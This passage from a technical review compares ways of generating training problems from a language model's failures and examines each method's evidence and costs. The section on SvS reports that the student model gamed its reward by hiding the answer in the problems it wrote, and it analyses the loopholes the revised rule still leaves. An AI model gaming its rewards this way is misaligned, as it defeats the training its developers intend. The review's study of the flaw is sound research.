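To assemble a set, the pipeline draws the first concept at random, with common concepts more likely to come up. It then scores every remaining concept *c* against the *k* concepts already chosen:

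$$\text{Score}(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} M[c, c_i] \;+\; \cos\!\Big(\vec e_c,\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\vec e_{c_i}\Big)$$

Here $M[c, c_i]$ is the number of concept lists in which *c* and $c_i$ appear together, and $\vec e_c$ is the embedding of *c*. The first term favours concepts that have appeared together before, and the second favours concepts with related meanings. The probability of choosing *c* is proportional to $\exp(\text{Score}(c)/\tau)$, so a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the choice more random.

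Suppose the set already contains "properties of circles" and "tangent lines". "Right triangles" appears in three lists with the first and two with the second, and its cosine similarity is 0.7, so it scores 5.7. "Volume of a cone" appears in one list with the first and none with the second, and its similarity is 0.6, so it scores 1.6. At a temperature of 1, the pipeline is about 60 times as likely to choose "right triangles" as "volume of a cone". At a temperature of 5, it is about 2.3 times as likely.

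A cosine can't exceed 1, while co-occurrence counts can grow with the number of lists, and the formula doesn't put the two terms on a common scale. The embedding term will therefore often do little more than break ties. The pipeline will then mostly reproduce combinations of concepts that already occur together, which keeps problems coherent but limits their novelty.

The teacher receives the chosen concepts, the topic and a difficulty level, which Liang and colleagues always set to "competition". The prompt doesn't include the failed problem. The teacher outlines how the concepts fit together, then writes a single question without a solution. A separate model supplies the reference answer.

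One of the paper's examples shows how far a new problem can end up from its seed. The failed problem has two points on opposite sides of a triangle's plane, each at equal distances from the three corners, and it involves the angle between two further planes. Its extracted concepts include "properties of equilateral triangles" and "distance and midpoint formulas in 3D space". Liang and colleagues present four linked problems:

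- **Simple:** two similar cones, with a question about the ratio of their surface areas. The student solved it on every attempt.
- **Medium:** two tangents to a circle from an outside point, with a question about the distance from that point to the centre. The student solved it half the time.
- **Hard:** a triangle's incircle (the circle that touches all three sides), with a question about its radius. The student matched the stored answer on 6.25% of attempts.
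- **Unsolvable:** a triangle in which D is the midpoint of BC, yet BD is 3 longer than DC.

Liang and colleagues describe these problems as closely aligned with the original, citing shared themes such as finding distances and understanding triangles. The match is looser than that description suggests. Three of the four problems are in plane geometry, and the one about cones requires only the rule that areas scale with the square of length. A student could master all four and still be unable to picture two points on opposite sides of a plane.

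The "hard" problem is also impossible. It requires the line from the incircle's centre to another point to be tangent to the incircle, but a line through a circle's centre always cuts the circle. The pipeline's usual difficulty filter would have removed this problem because its solve rate is below 25%, but it still shows what can go wrong when a teacher has to invent a configuration from a list of concepts without a working problem to imitate. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, Liang and colleagues had language models rate problems on criteria including accuracy and solvability, and this quality check rejected 78% of the problems it examined.

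### STAT-Syn: writing for a named skill

He and colleagues also keep the failed problem out of the writing prompt, but for each missing skill they give the teacher three questions with solutions, picked at random from the MATH training questions that require that skill.

The stronger model then has to explain how the questions relate to the skill, draft a design, and write a new question of similar difficulty. The instructions forbid changing the names or numbers in an existing question and presenting the result as new. The pipeline requests two new questions per skill and three solutions to each, and keeps a question if at least two of its solutions agree.

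Anyone repeating the method will have to resolve two discrepancies in how He and colleagues describe it. They report about 4,000 new questions, but the procedure yields at most 3,000, because it starts from 500 difficult questions with at most three skills each and produces two new questions per skill. They also name GPT-4o-mini as the teacher in the main text, but in the appendix they describe the stronger GPT-4o as writing the questions.

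In the ellipse example, where the student understood the geometry but mishandled the last equation, STAT-Syn produced an equation to solve, with no ellipse in it. This approach works only if the diagnosis is right, but here it gave a problem closer to the actual mistake than any LLM2LLM would generate, though further from the seed in subject.

He and colleagues also tested whether writing new questions is worth the effort. They compared it with STAT-Sel, a cheaper version of their method that uses the same skill profile to select existing training questions. Both versions used 9,500 question-and-answer pairs.

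| Student | Before training | Selecting questions | Writing questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.5 | 36.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.4 | 44.1 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.3 | 20.7 | 20.4 |

*Average score (%) across nine sets of mathematics problems, after supervised fine-tuning.*

Most of the gain came with either kind of skill-based data, and writing new questions made almost no difference to the average. Two of the nine sets have only 30 problems each, so one extra solution there raises the average by about 0.4 points. The last two columns differ by the equivalent of one or two such solutions.

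New questions helped more on the difficult part of the MATH test, where all three students scored higher with them than with selected questions: 31.7% against 26.6%, 49.2% against 47.6%, and 18.3% against 15.6%. If a large collection of suitable problems exists, it makes sense to select from it first and have a teacher write problems where the collection has too few.

### Logics-STEM: writing from documents near the failure

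LLM2LLM, SwS and STAT-Syn all rely on the teacher to supply whatever the student lacks. Xu and colleagues (January 2026) bring in documents for failures that come from missing knowledge, such as a fact in chemistry, because practising more problems like those already in the training set won't teach the student that fact.

They collected academic papers, textbooks and technical reports, converted them to structured text, and kept those that scored well for fluency and information density. They then tested an 8-billion-parameter student on science and mathematics benchmarks and gathered the questions it got wrong. For each of these questions, they retrieved the 30 documents with the closest embeddings.

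The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, wrote two question-and-answer pairs from each document. It was told to write questions that require deep reasoning about the document's main points. The teacher then answered each question again without seeing its first answer, and agreement between the two answers served as a check. Each failure can produce up to 60 pairs, so the final set of about 30,000 must have come from at least 500 failures.

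The teacher is not given the question the student failed, so that question affects the new problems only through retrieval. If its embedding lies close to documents on the right subject, the new problems will be relevant.

The second answer also limits how much new knowledge the documents can add. The teacher writes it without the document, so it has to recall the answer or work it out from the question alone. If the question depends on a fact the teacher hasn't learned, the two answers will probably differ. Xu and colleagues settle those cases by a majority vote among further attempts by the model, which doesn't help if the model lacks the fact. The documents are therefore more reliable for directing the teacher to useful subjects than for adding to its knowledge.

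The failure-driven stage produced modest gains. Before it, fine-tuning on 2.2 million reasoning examples had raised the student's score on HMMT, a university-run mathematics competition for school students, from 42.3% to 71.5%. RLVR on the new problems then raised it to 74.8%. During the same stage, the student's score rose from 85.6% to 87.1% on AIME 2025, another school competition, and from 73.1% to 73.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

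Even this gain may have come partly from the reward. Xu and colleagues gave longer wrong attempts extra reward and penalized repetition. Without those additions, the student scored 70.8% on HMMT and 85.0% on AIME 2025, slightly below its starting scores, so the new problems may have contributed little on their own.

Supervised fine-tuning on the new data also had mixed results. With 34,000 synthetic examples alone, the student's scores fell on all six benchmarks tested. With 30,000 of the earlier training examples mixed in, four scores rose above their starting level, one stayed the same and one fell.

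Xu and colleagues collected failures from benchmarks such as AIME 2025 and MATH-500 and then reported results on the same benchmarks. The student didn't train on the test questions, but it did train on material chosen because it resembled them.

### How far a new problem can stray

LLM2LLM stays closest to the failed problem and adds the least variety. If the student's mistake comes from the problem's structure, a variant with the same structure will give it practice on that weakness without a diagnosis. But the student may learn little more than how to recognise that structure. Shallow rewriting is a bigger drawback when the student never solves the seed problem.

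Problems that needed the same skill as a failed question helped students more than problems on the same topic. He and colleagues compared STAT-Syn with a version that gave the teacher model training questions whose embeddings were close to the failed question's, without naming a skill. Both versions produced the same amount of data and checked answers by agreement. All three students scored higher on average with STAT-Syn, by 4.2, 3.0 and 1.6 points.

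When Xu and colleagues loosened the relevance threshold and retrieved more documents for each failure, the student got worse, although it had more data. They suspect that the additional documents had too little to do with the original failures.

Another of their experiments is harder to fit with this explanation. They trained one student on problems derived from failed science questions and another on problems derived from failed mathematics questions. The student trained on science-derived problems scored higher on HMMT, a mathematics competition (74.8% against 70.4%). Xu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning in science questions transfers more widely. But the gap is little more than one of HMMT's 30 problems, so it may not appear if the experiment were repeated.

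### Cost and the teacher's own ability

The four methods spend their computation in different places and ask for different abilities from the teacher.

| Method | Main cost | What the teacher must do well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM2LLM | Retraining the student in every round | Follow a worked solution with new details, without slips |
| SwS | Writing about 25 candidates for each problem in the final set | Invent a consistent problem from concepts alone |
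| STAT-Syn | Diagnosing each failure and solving each new question three times | Name the missing skill, write for it and solve the result |
| Logics-STEM | Preparing the documents and answering each question at least twice | Draw a hard, self-contained question out of a document |

LLM2LLM is cheap to run at small scale. With 74 GSM8K seeds, the calls to GPT-3.5 cost $0.35, and training and testing the student took 3.3 hours on four A100 processors. With 747 seeds, the figures were $3.64 and 14.5 hours. SwS costs much more because it has a million candidates, which language models rate several times.

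The teacher model in LLM2LLM sees the worked answer to each failed problem, so it doesn't need to solve the problem itself. But it writes each new question and answer together, and the filters check only format and overlap, so its mistakes end up in the training set. Lee and colleagues tested how much the choice of teacher matters by changing only the teacher.

| Teacher | 74 seeds | 149 seeds | 373 seeds |
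| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B | 11.8% | 17.6% | 19.3% |
| Airoboros-L2-70B | 15.0% | 19.3% | 21.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6% | 25.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 19.8% | 25.8% | 28.4% |

*GSM8K test accuracy of Llama-2-7B after LLM2LLM.*

Replacing Llama-2-70B with GPT-3.5 as the teacher added about eight points, but moving to the stronger GPT-4-Turbo added at most 1.4 more. For school-level problems, a teacher seems to need some competence, but ability beyond that adds little. The models are all far out of date now, so only this pattern is still of interest.

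The teachers' rewrites of one seed problem suggest that the weaker teachers either changed too little or introduced ambiguity. In the seed, Katrina earns $5 for joining a recycling programme and $5 for each friend she refers, and each friend also gets $5. GPT-4-Turbo moved the story to a library and GPT-3.5 moved it to a fitness centre, while Airoboros changed only the name and the numbers. In Llama-2-70B's version, Joe is promised $10 for every friend he refers and then learns that he will receive "another $10 per friend". It isn't clear whether he earns $10 or $20 for each of his 11 friends, so the total could be $220 or $330.

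Later evidence on the choice of teacher is less direct. He et al. (2025) argue that a teacher need not be much stronger than its student, since the teacher, GPT-4o-mini, scores 69.1% on MATH and the student, Qwen2.5-3B, scores 55.8%. The student did improve, so a moderate gap can be enough, but this comparison doesn't show how a weaker or stronger teacher would have affected the result.

Liang and colleagues, also in 2025, came closer to a test by having a 14-billion-parameter student write its own problems in place of the 70-billion-parameter teacher. The student's average score rose by 1.2 points over ordinary RLVR. With the larger teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student gained 10.0 points and a 32-billion-parameter student gained 7.7. The 14-billion-parameter student also tended to write easy problems, and it solved nearly half of them on every attempt. But it also replaced the teacher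 in checking the problems' quality and producing the reference answers, so its problem writing may not explain the smaller gain. Gains also vary between students, and one with 3 billion parameters improved by only 2.5 points even with the larger teacher.

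## Building trainable problems from ones the model never solves

It is difficult to write useful variants of a problem that the student model never solves. The student will probably also fail a variant that keeps everything that made the original hard, but a variant that is easy enough to train on may no longer require the skill the student lacks.

Lu and colleagues measured how well direct prompting turns problems a model never solves into trainable ones. They gave teacher models a failed problem with a correct solution and asked for new problems that test the same skills without simply rewriting the original. They counted a new problem as usable if the student, gpt-oss-120b, solved it in one to seven of eight attempts and finished at least one correct attempt within 16,000 tokens. The teachers wrote 2,494 problems from about 1,250 seed problems that the student had failed all eight times,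 and 31.7% of the new problems were usable. More than half of the seeds produced no usable problem.

Most of the problems at the right difficulty were shallow. GPT-5.6 judged 300 problems that the student solved some of the time. It gave each problem two scores from 1 to 5, one for how much the problem needed the seed's reasoning and one for whether it was new or just the seed with different names and numbers. Only 3.0% scored at least 4 on both.

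### How MagicBeanStalk builds a problem

Lu and colleagues' method, MagicBeanStalk, breaks the failed problem into parts, replaces them, and combines the new parts in the same way.

1. Strong models attempt the seed until one of them reaches the stored answer.
2. A teacher lists the skills in that solution and writes two or three easier problems that cover them, each with a worked solution. It breaks these down in turn, to a depth of at most three levels.
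3. A student model that scored zero on the parent problem tries it again with the subproblems and their solutions in its prompt. If no student model improves, the teacher tries a different breakdown, with up to three retries.
4. For each problem at the bottom of the tree, the teacher writes harder variants. The pipeline rejects any that the weakest student model solves more than 80% of the time.
5. The teacher combines the new subproblems into a new parent, following the pattern by which the original ones fitted together, and repeats this up to the top of the tree. The pipeline rejects parents that the weakest student model solves more than 62.5% of the time.
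6. The student that will do the training attempts each finished problem eight times, and the pipeline keeps the usable ones.

The table shows a small invented tree. The whole problem is in the bottom row and its two subproblems are above it.

| Part | Original | New |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several changes in a row | A £40 hat goes up by 50%, then down by 10%. What does it cost? (£54) | A tank holds 500 litres. It loses 20%, gains half of what is left, then loses 10%. How much does it hold? (540) |
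| Working backwards | After a 10% rise, a bag costs £33. What did it cost before? (£30) | A tank loses 20% of its water and then another 30 litres, which leaves 130. How much did it hold? (200) |
| Whole problem | A shop raises a coat's price by 25%, then takes 20% off the new price. With 10% tax added, the coat costs £88. What was the first price? (£80) | A tank loses 20% of its water, gains half of what is left, then loses 30 litres. It now holds 450. How much did it hold at first? (400) |

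Suppose the student fails the coat problem eight times, but solves it in three of eight attempts after reading the solutions to the hat and bag problems. The breakdown passes step 3, and the teacher writes the tank problems. If the student solves the last of these in two of eight attempts, it goes into the training set. A direct variant would probably have used another shop with other percentages, and a student could solve it by dividing the final price by all the multipliers. That shortcut gives the wrong answer, 375, on the tank problem.

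The finished problems are often easier than the seed. The student solved 55.4% of them some of the time, compared with 36.8% of the direct variants. The reason isn't obvious, since the new subproblems are harder than the old ones, the teacher is told to match the original parent's difficulty, and the checks in steps 4 and 5 reject only problems that are too easy. One likely explanation, which applies to both methods, is that the seeds are among the hardest problems in a large collection, so even a closely related problem will usually be easier. Much of the selection for the right difficulty therefore happens in the final filter.

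### Whether an easier problem helps with the hard one

The method assumes that a subproblem can supply what the student lacks. Lu and colleagues tested this assumption without training the student, using 98 hard seeds. For each seed, they put one easier subproblem and its solution in the student's prompt, after a judging model had checked that they didn't give away the seed's answer. The student then solved 78 of the 98 seeds at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. Resampling alone would explain only a small part of the improvement.

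Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the Right Questions*, found that the effect of an easier problem depends heavily on which one the solver sees. In their method, ARQ, one model writes an easier "stepping stone" problem and another solves it before attempting the target. They wrote 20 stepping stones for each of 160 competition problems and measured the solver's success rate with each one. The best stepping stone for each problem raised the rate by 13% on average, while the best of 20 unrelated competition problems gave no improvement. But many stepping stones lowered the rate, either because they misled the solver or because it solved them incorrectly and reused the wrong solution on the target. On a set of 100 hard problems, an average stepping stone raised accuracy only from 69.8% to 72.8%.

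Choosing the best stone requires the answer to the target problem, which is available to a training pipeline but not to a solver during a test. Step 3 of MagicBeanStalk uses that answer. In one check of this step, only 6 of 22 breakdowns with correct solutions helped a student model solve the parent problem.

Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing several stones. When the writer was given the target and the earlier stones each time, going from one stone to three added 3.9 points to average accuracy. When it wrote each stone only to help with the previous one, accuracy fluctuated or fell. Any recursive method could run into this, since a problem two or three steps down may no longer have much to do with the target. MagicBeanStalk checks each level only against the level above, so its lower levels could also drift from the target.

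Hu and colleagues trained the models that write ARQ's stepping stones, but not the solver. They used the solver's success rate to pick good and bad examples for this training. The average benefit of stepping stones from an 8-billion-parameter writer rose from 0.6% to 3.1%.

### Yield and cost

MagicBeanStalk produced at least one usable problem from 74.7% of the 1,250 hard seeds, compared with 43.8% for direct variants. It also used far more tokens per seed, so Lu and colleagues ran a second comparison on 64 seeds, giving direct prompting slightly more tokens than MagicBeanStalk (16.0 million against 14.3 million).

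| Seeds with a problem that... | Direct, one each | Direct, similar tokens | MagicBeanStalk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| needs the seed's reasoning | 48 | 61 | 52 |
| is new | 17 | 29 | 45 |
| the student sometimes solves | 32 | 56 | 48 |
| meets all three conditions | 3 | 13 | 28 |

*Number of seeds out of 64. The judging model had to give at least 3 out of 5 for reasoning and for novelty.*

When the two methods used a similar number of tokens, direct prompting found a problem of suitable difficulty for more seeds than MagicBeanStalk did. MagicBeanStalk's advantage in the larger comparison may therefore come mostly from using more tokens. It did keep an advantage in novelty, because direct prompting wrote 387 problems but found a new one for fewer than half of these seeds.

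The 14.3 million tokens come to about 223,000 per seed, or roughly 280 million for 1,250 seeds, many of them from expensive models. Lu and colleagues say they did not try to reduce this cost, and some of it is probably avoidable. Trees with a single level gave 1,345 usable problems from 840 seeds, and allowing three levels raised this only to 1,533 problems from 956 seeds. Asking for harder subproblems in step 4 raised the number of seeds that gave usable problems from one in ten to three in ten, but ten seeds are too few to draw a conclusion. These checks all measure how many usable problems are produced, so they don't show which steps make the problems better for training.

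### What training on the problems achieved

In the most direct test of the problems' value, Lu and colleagues started from about 2,200 seeds, some that the student never solved and some that it sometimes solved. They trained gpt-oss-120b for one epoch on the seeds themselves, on direct variants of them, or on the same number of MagicBeanStalk problems. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from about 56% before training to 65.3% with the seeds, 63.9% with direct variants and 69.2% with MagicBeanStalk. The four sets have 120 problems in total, so the gap between direct variants and MagicBeanStalk amounts to about six problems, and the gap between the seeds and direct variants amounts to fewer than two.

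In longer runs, MagicBeanStalk raised the average over eight benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8%. Training on existing problems that the student sometimes solved raised the average to 67.0%, so selecting problems without building new ones gave about two thirds of the gain. Training on the MagicBeanStalk problems also raised another model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, from 72.4% to 77.9%, although Lu and colleagues hadn't adjusted their difficulty for that model.

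These scores come from tests with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. A separate evaluation shows how much the limit matters.

| Training data | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.3 | 75.9 |
| Existing problems, sometimes solved | 67.1 | 72.0 |
| Direct variants | 66.4 | 75.6 |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.6 | 77.4 |

*Average accuracy (%) of gpt-oss-120b on eight mathematics benchmarks.*

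Doubling the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 helped the untrained model more than any of the training did, and it cut MagicBeanStalk's advantage from 8.3 points to 1.5. Much of the headline gain therefore probably comes from learning to finish within 16,000 tokens. Better evidence of new ability comes from 47 very hard competition problems, where accuracy at 32,000 tokens rose from 16.2% to 27.1%, compared with 20.6% for direct variants.

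Training had less effect on the seeds themselves. The untrained model solved 9.5% of the 1,250 hard seeds at least once when it tried them again. The student solved 25.0% after training on MagicBeanStalk problems and 23.2% after training on direct variants, so MagicBeanStalk was barely better on these seeds despite requiring more resources.

### Chains of easy, medium and hard problems in code

A simpler approach is to keep the hard problem and add easier versions of it. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, tested whether the link between the versions matters. A teacher took hard programming problems and wrote a medium and an easy version of each, making 1,012 chains. In one chain, the easy problem asks for the smallest angle between two compass bearings. The medium one asks for the smallest sector that covers a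 list of bearings, and the hard one asks for such a sector at every point of a map.

For comparison, they assembled 3,036 problems with the same spread of difficulty but no link between the easy, medium and hard ones. They then trained Qwen3-8B on each set using RLVR.

The chains helped the student solve more of the medium and hard training problems, but made only a marginal difference on separate benchmarks. The chains gave a modest advantage when training moved sharply from easy to medium to hard problems, and their effect was less consistent when training mixed the levels more.

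The student may have learned to handle bearings, for example, without getting better at programming in general. The unlinked set also covered three times as many underlying tasks, and that variety may have offset any benefit from the chains. Sancaktar and colleagues measured difficulty with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, so some of the "easy" problems may not have been easy for the student. Their result still weakens the case for using stepping stones as training data, because it suggests that well-chosen difficulty provides most of the benefit even when the problems are unrelated.

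### Simplifying without a teacher

All the methods so far rely on a capable model to supply solutions. *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) avoids this by working on integrals, where a program can check an answer numerically without knowing the correct one. The student writes easier versions of a hard integral, then easier versions of those, and trains on the whole tree of problems using GRPO.

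Asking the model only for easier versions of an integral produced a lot of repetition. Simonds and Yoshiyama therefore had the model list ways of changing an integral, such as lowering an exponent, and included three to five of these in each prompt. They also asked for ten variants at a time and varied the sampling temperature.

Trained with 10 integrals and about 500 variants of each, Llama 3.2 3B went from 1% to 82% accuracy on 100 test integrals. When trained on the 10 originals alone, it never passed 3% and soon fell to zero. This shows that the model needed easier problems, but not that they had to be derived from the hard ones. Training it on 5,000 unrelated integrals of mixed difficulty would have tested whether they did.

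The paper's own example suggests that the simplification was quite unreliable:

$$\int \frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int \frac{x^2}{x^4+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int \frac{1}{x^2+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int \frac{1}{x^2}\,dx$$

The first denominator is $(x^2+1)^2$, so the original problem reduces to the third integral. The second integral, which is supposed to be easier, is the hardest of the four. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants were harder than their parents, and about 8% were effectively unsolvable. Unsolvable variants produce no GRPO update, so the method can tolerate many of them.

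### Training for a single problem

Variants can also help a model solve one particular problem. After training a 7-billion-parameter model with LADDER, Simonds and Yoshiyama tested it on the 20 questions of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam, where it scored 73%. For each question it got wrong, they generated about 800 variants and trained the model on them for 100 steps, then undid this training before the next question. The score rose to 90%, or three to four more questions. They counted a question as solved if the model produced a correct answer at any point during those steps, so the 90% isn't comparable with ordinary accuracy. But sampling the LADDER model 100 times per question scored lower, so training on the variants seems to have helped.

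AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing proofs in Lean, does this on a much larger scale. For a hard theorem, it generates simplifications, generalisations and other variants, then trains on them, using Lean to check every proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, report that AlphaProof proved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after two to three days of this training for each.

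| Computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

*Share of problems proved. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.*

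The last row uses 1,000 times as much computation as the longest search, so the table doesn't show that variants are a better use of computation than more search. Search gained about four points on both sets for every tenfold increase in computation. If it continued at that rate, which is optimistic, 500 TPU-days of search would prove about 56% of the Olympiad problems and 53% of the Putnam ones. The benefit of variants over search alone could be as little as two or three points.

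### Giving part of the solution as a hint

A pipeline can keep the failed problem and show the student the beginning of a solution, instead of writing a new problem. Zhu and Han (2026) tried this with Qwen3-1.7B in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*. Of 2,000 competition problems, the model failed 147 in all 64 attempts, and they had a stronger model write step-by-step solutions to those.

| Share of the solution shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
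| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved at least once in eight attempts | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

Showing the student a quarter of the solution made a third of these problems trainable. But the student won't have hints later, so training has to withdraw them. Zhu and Han's method keeps a maximum hint length for each problem. If a solution has six steps, the student at first sees a random number of them, from zero to six, each time the problem comes up, so one visit in seven has no hint. If at least half of its attempts succeed with two steps showing, two becomes the new maximum, and one visit in three has no hint. Failures never raise the maximum. By the end of training, about 60% of visits had no hint.

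They trained on 128 of these problems and compared the result with ordinary GRPO on all 2,000, using the same number of training steps.

| Training | Average of nine benchmarks | 22 held-out problems, never solved before | Pass@256 on AIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.8 | 0.6 | 57.8 |
| GRPO on 2,000 problems | 44.3 | 23.9 | 60.0 |
| GRPO on 128 problems with hints | 47.3 | 31.8 | 70.0 |

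The gain at pass@256 suggests that the student could solve problems it couldn't solve before. Copying the solutions doesn't explain the result, since supervised fine-tuning on the same 128 solutions reached an average of only 39.8%. The comparison with ordinary GRPO is less conclusive, because that run had no help from a stronger model. A run with hints on 128 ordinary problems would show how much choosing unsolved problems contributed.

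However, showing more of a solution isn't always better. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared full solutions with solved easier problems in a different kind of training. The student model writes an attempt, a frozen copy of the same model scores every token, and the student learns to match those scores. Only the copy is given the full solution or the easier problems. With the models' long reasoning mode off, students scored 9 to 13 points lower when the copy was given a correct solution than when it was given easier problems. With that mode on, the scores differed by no more than about half a point.

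### Choosing between hints and new problems

Neither Zhu and Han nor Lu and colleagues compare hints with newly built problems on the same student model. Judged by compute and the risk of wrong answers, hints are the better first choice when a stronger model can solve the failed problems and its solutions divide into steps. Hints need one solution per problem, and the stored answer stays valid. MagicBeanStalk needs hundreds of thousands of tokens per seed, and every new answer could be wrong.

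Hints add no variety, however. Judging from Zhu and Han's batch size, their student probably practised each of its 128 problems about 1,200 times. New problems are more likely to be worth generating when there are only a few seeds or when the model must use the skill in many different settings. If the aim is only to solve more problems like the seeds, direct variants are worth trying before MagicBeanStalk, since the two did almost equally well on such problems.

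If no available model can solve the seed, hints and MagicBeanStalk both fail at the first step. Simplifying the problem, as LADDER and AlphaProof do, can still work if the verifier doesn't need a stored answer. Training on variants of a single problem takes so much compute that it makes sense only when the solution to that problem is valuable in itself.

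## Letting the model write its own practice problems

Most of the methods so far need a teacher stronger than the student. Liang and colleagues list the computation and time that SwS's teacher models require as a limitation. They also point out that a developer training the best available model has no stronger one to supply answers. Having the student write its own problems is one way to avoid both difficulties.

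### How SvS turns correct solutions into new problems

*Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from some of the same researchers, does this with a method called SvS (self-play with variational problem synthesis). Each training step runs as follows.

1. The student attempts 256 existing problems, eight times each.
2. SvS takes the problems that the student solved between one and four times out of eight as seeds.
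3. For each correct attempt at a seed, the student reads its own solution, without the original problem, and writes eight problems that could have led to that solution.
4. The student attempts each new problem eight times. An attempt counts as correct if its answer matches the answer to the original problem.
5. GRPO updates the student on solving the old problems, solving the new ones and writing the new ones, all together.

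Suppose the student solves the coat problem twice in eight attempts. In one correct solution, a 20% rise takes £50 to £60, 20% of £60 is £12, and the coat therefore costs £48. The student might use this solution to write a new problem: "A tank holds 50 litres. It gains 20%, then loses 20% of what it now holds. How many litres are left?" The reference answer is 48, copied from the coat problem.

A seed needs at least one success, so SvS can't start from a problem the student always fails. But it chooses its seeds again at every step, so a problem can become a seed as soon as the student begins to solve it.

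As printed, the algorithm generates new problems from every correct attempt, so easier seeds get more practice, which is odd for a method aimed at weaknesses. Each correct attempt at a seed leads to 8 new problems and 64 attempts at them, so a seed solved four times leads to 32 problems and 256 attempts. Using only one correct solution per seed would give every solved seed the same amount of practice.

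### What reusing the answer saves

In SwS, a separate reasoning model answers each new problem several times, and the pipeline keeps the problem only if at least half the answers agree. SvS skips this stage. It uses the student's eight attempts at a new problem to check whether the original problem's answer still fits, measure the difficulty, and provide training rollouts, so little computation is wasted.

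But the copied answer may be wrong for the new problem. When the student reconstructs a problem from a solution, it may leave out or change a condition. If it writes that the shop "takes off 20% of the original price", the true answer is £50, but the reference answer is still £48. The solution may also have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a problem that fits that reasoning may have a different answer. SvS's only evidence that the reference answer is right is that the student sometimes reaches it.

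### Answers hidden in the questions

At first, Liang and colleagues rewarded the student for any new problem that it could then solve at least once. If $a$ is the share of attempts that match the original answer, the reward for writing the problem was

$$R = 1 \ \text{ if } a > 0, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The student exploited this any-success rule by putting heavy hints, and sometimes the answer itself, into the new problems. This was easy because it had access to the full solution. The problems became trivial, so there was little to learn from solving them.

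The model has an incentive to write problems that contain their own answers, because these earn the reward every time. A sound problem that the student solves a quarter of the time earns nothing if the student fails all eight attempts, which has a 10% chance of happening.

Liang and colleagues replaced this with a middle-range rule:

$$R = 1 \ \text{ if } 0.125 \le a \le 0.625, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

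The student earns a reward for writing a problem only if it then solves that problem between one and five times out of eight. If the problem gives away the answer, the student solves it all eight times and earns nothing for writing it. GRPO compares the eight problems written from one solution. If three of them earn the reward, each of those has an advantage of +1.29 and each of the other five has −0.77, so training makes problems that give away the answer less likely.

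The table applies both rules to four invented problems based on the coat solution.

| New problem | True answer | Attempts that give 48 | Any-success rule | Middle-range rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tank problem above | 48 | 3 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| A coat's price rises from £50 to £60, then the shop takes off £12. What does it cost? | 48 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| A £50 coat goes up by 20%, then the shop takes off 20% of the original price. What does it cost? | 50 | 3 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
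| The coat problem again, with a jacket | 48 | 2 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

### What the middle-range rule still rewards

The third row is the most harmful case. A student that has half learned to apply the second percentage to the new price may do so here, where that is the wrong method. GRPO then rewards three wrong attempts, penalises any that correctly answer £50, and rewards the student for having written the problem. The lower limit is also lenient, because it requires only one match in eight attempts, which could be a lucky guess when all the answers are small whole numbers.

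The rule also rewards copies of the seed problem. SvS chooses seeds that the student solves in one to four of eight attempts, and rewards new problems that it solves in one to five. A problem with a true solve rate of 25% has a 90% chance of landing in the rewarded range, and one with a rate of 50% has an 85% chance, so a student that restates the seed will usually earn the reward. The prompt contains a worked solution instead of the original problem, but the solution tends to repeat most of the problem.

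Liang and colleagues print one complete example, in which the new problems stay close to the seed. The original problem defines a quadratic *p* by *p*(1) = 1, *p*(2) = 3 and *p*(3) = 2. It asks for *m* + *n*, where the fraction *m*/*n* is the only non-integer solution of *p*(*p*(*x*)) = *x*. All eight new problems define *p* by the same three values and repeat nearly all of the original wording. The student solved each one between three and seven times out of eight, and three of the problems earned the reward.

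The answer to one of those three problems is *m* + *n*, but the problem never defines *m* or *n*. The student still matched the reference answer in half its attempts, perhaps because competition problems often use these letters for the numerator and denominator of a fraction. Leaving out information tends to make a problem harder, so a rule that rewards difficulty can also reward vagueness.

A restated seed still gives the student more attempts at a problem of useful difficulty, but it adds little variety, which was one reason for writing new problems.

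### How much SvS helped

In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for 600 steps on DAPO-17k, a set of competition problems with whole-number answers. They compared SvS with ordinary RLVR and with two versions of RLVR with more training. One continued until the student had trained on as many attempts as in SvS. The other gave the student a second batch of attempts at the problems SvS would have used as seeds.

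| Training | AIME 2024, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@32 | Six benchmarks, pass@1 | Six benchmarks, pass@32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLVR | 52.5 | 42.4 | 22.5 | 44.6 |
| Longer RLVR | 57.0 | 48.0 | 24.6 | 46.3 |
| Extra attempts at hard problems | 64.2 | 54.6 | 21.7 | 50.9 |
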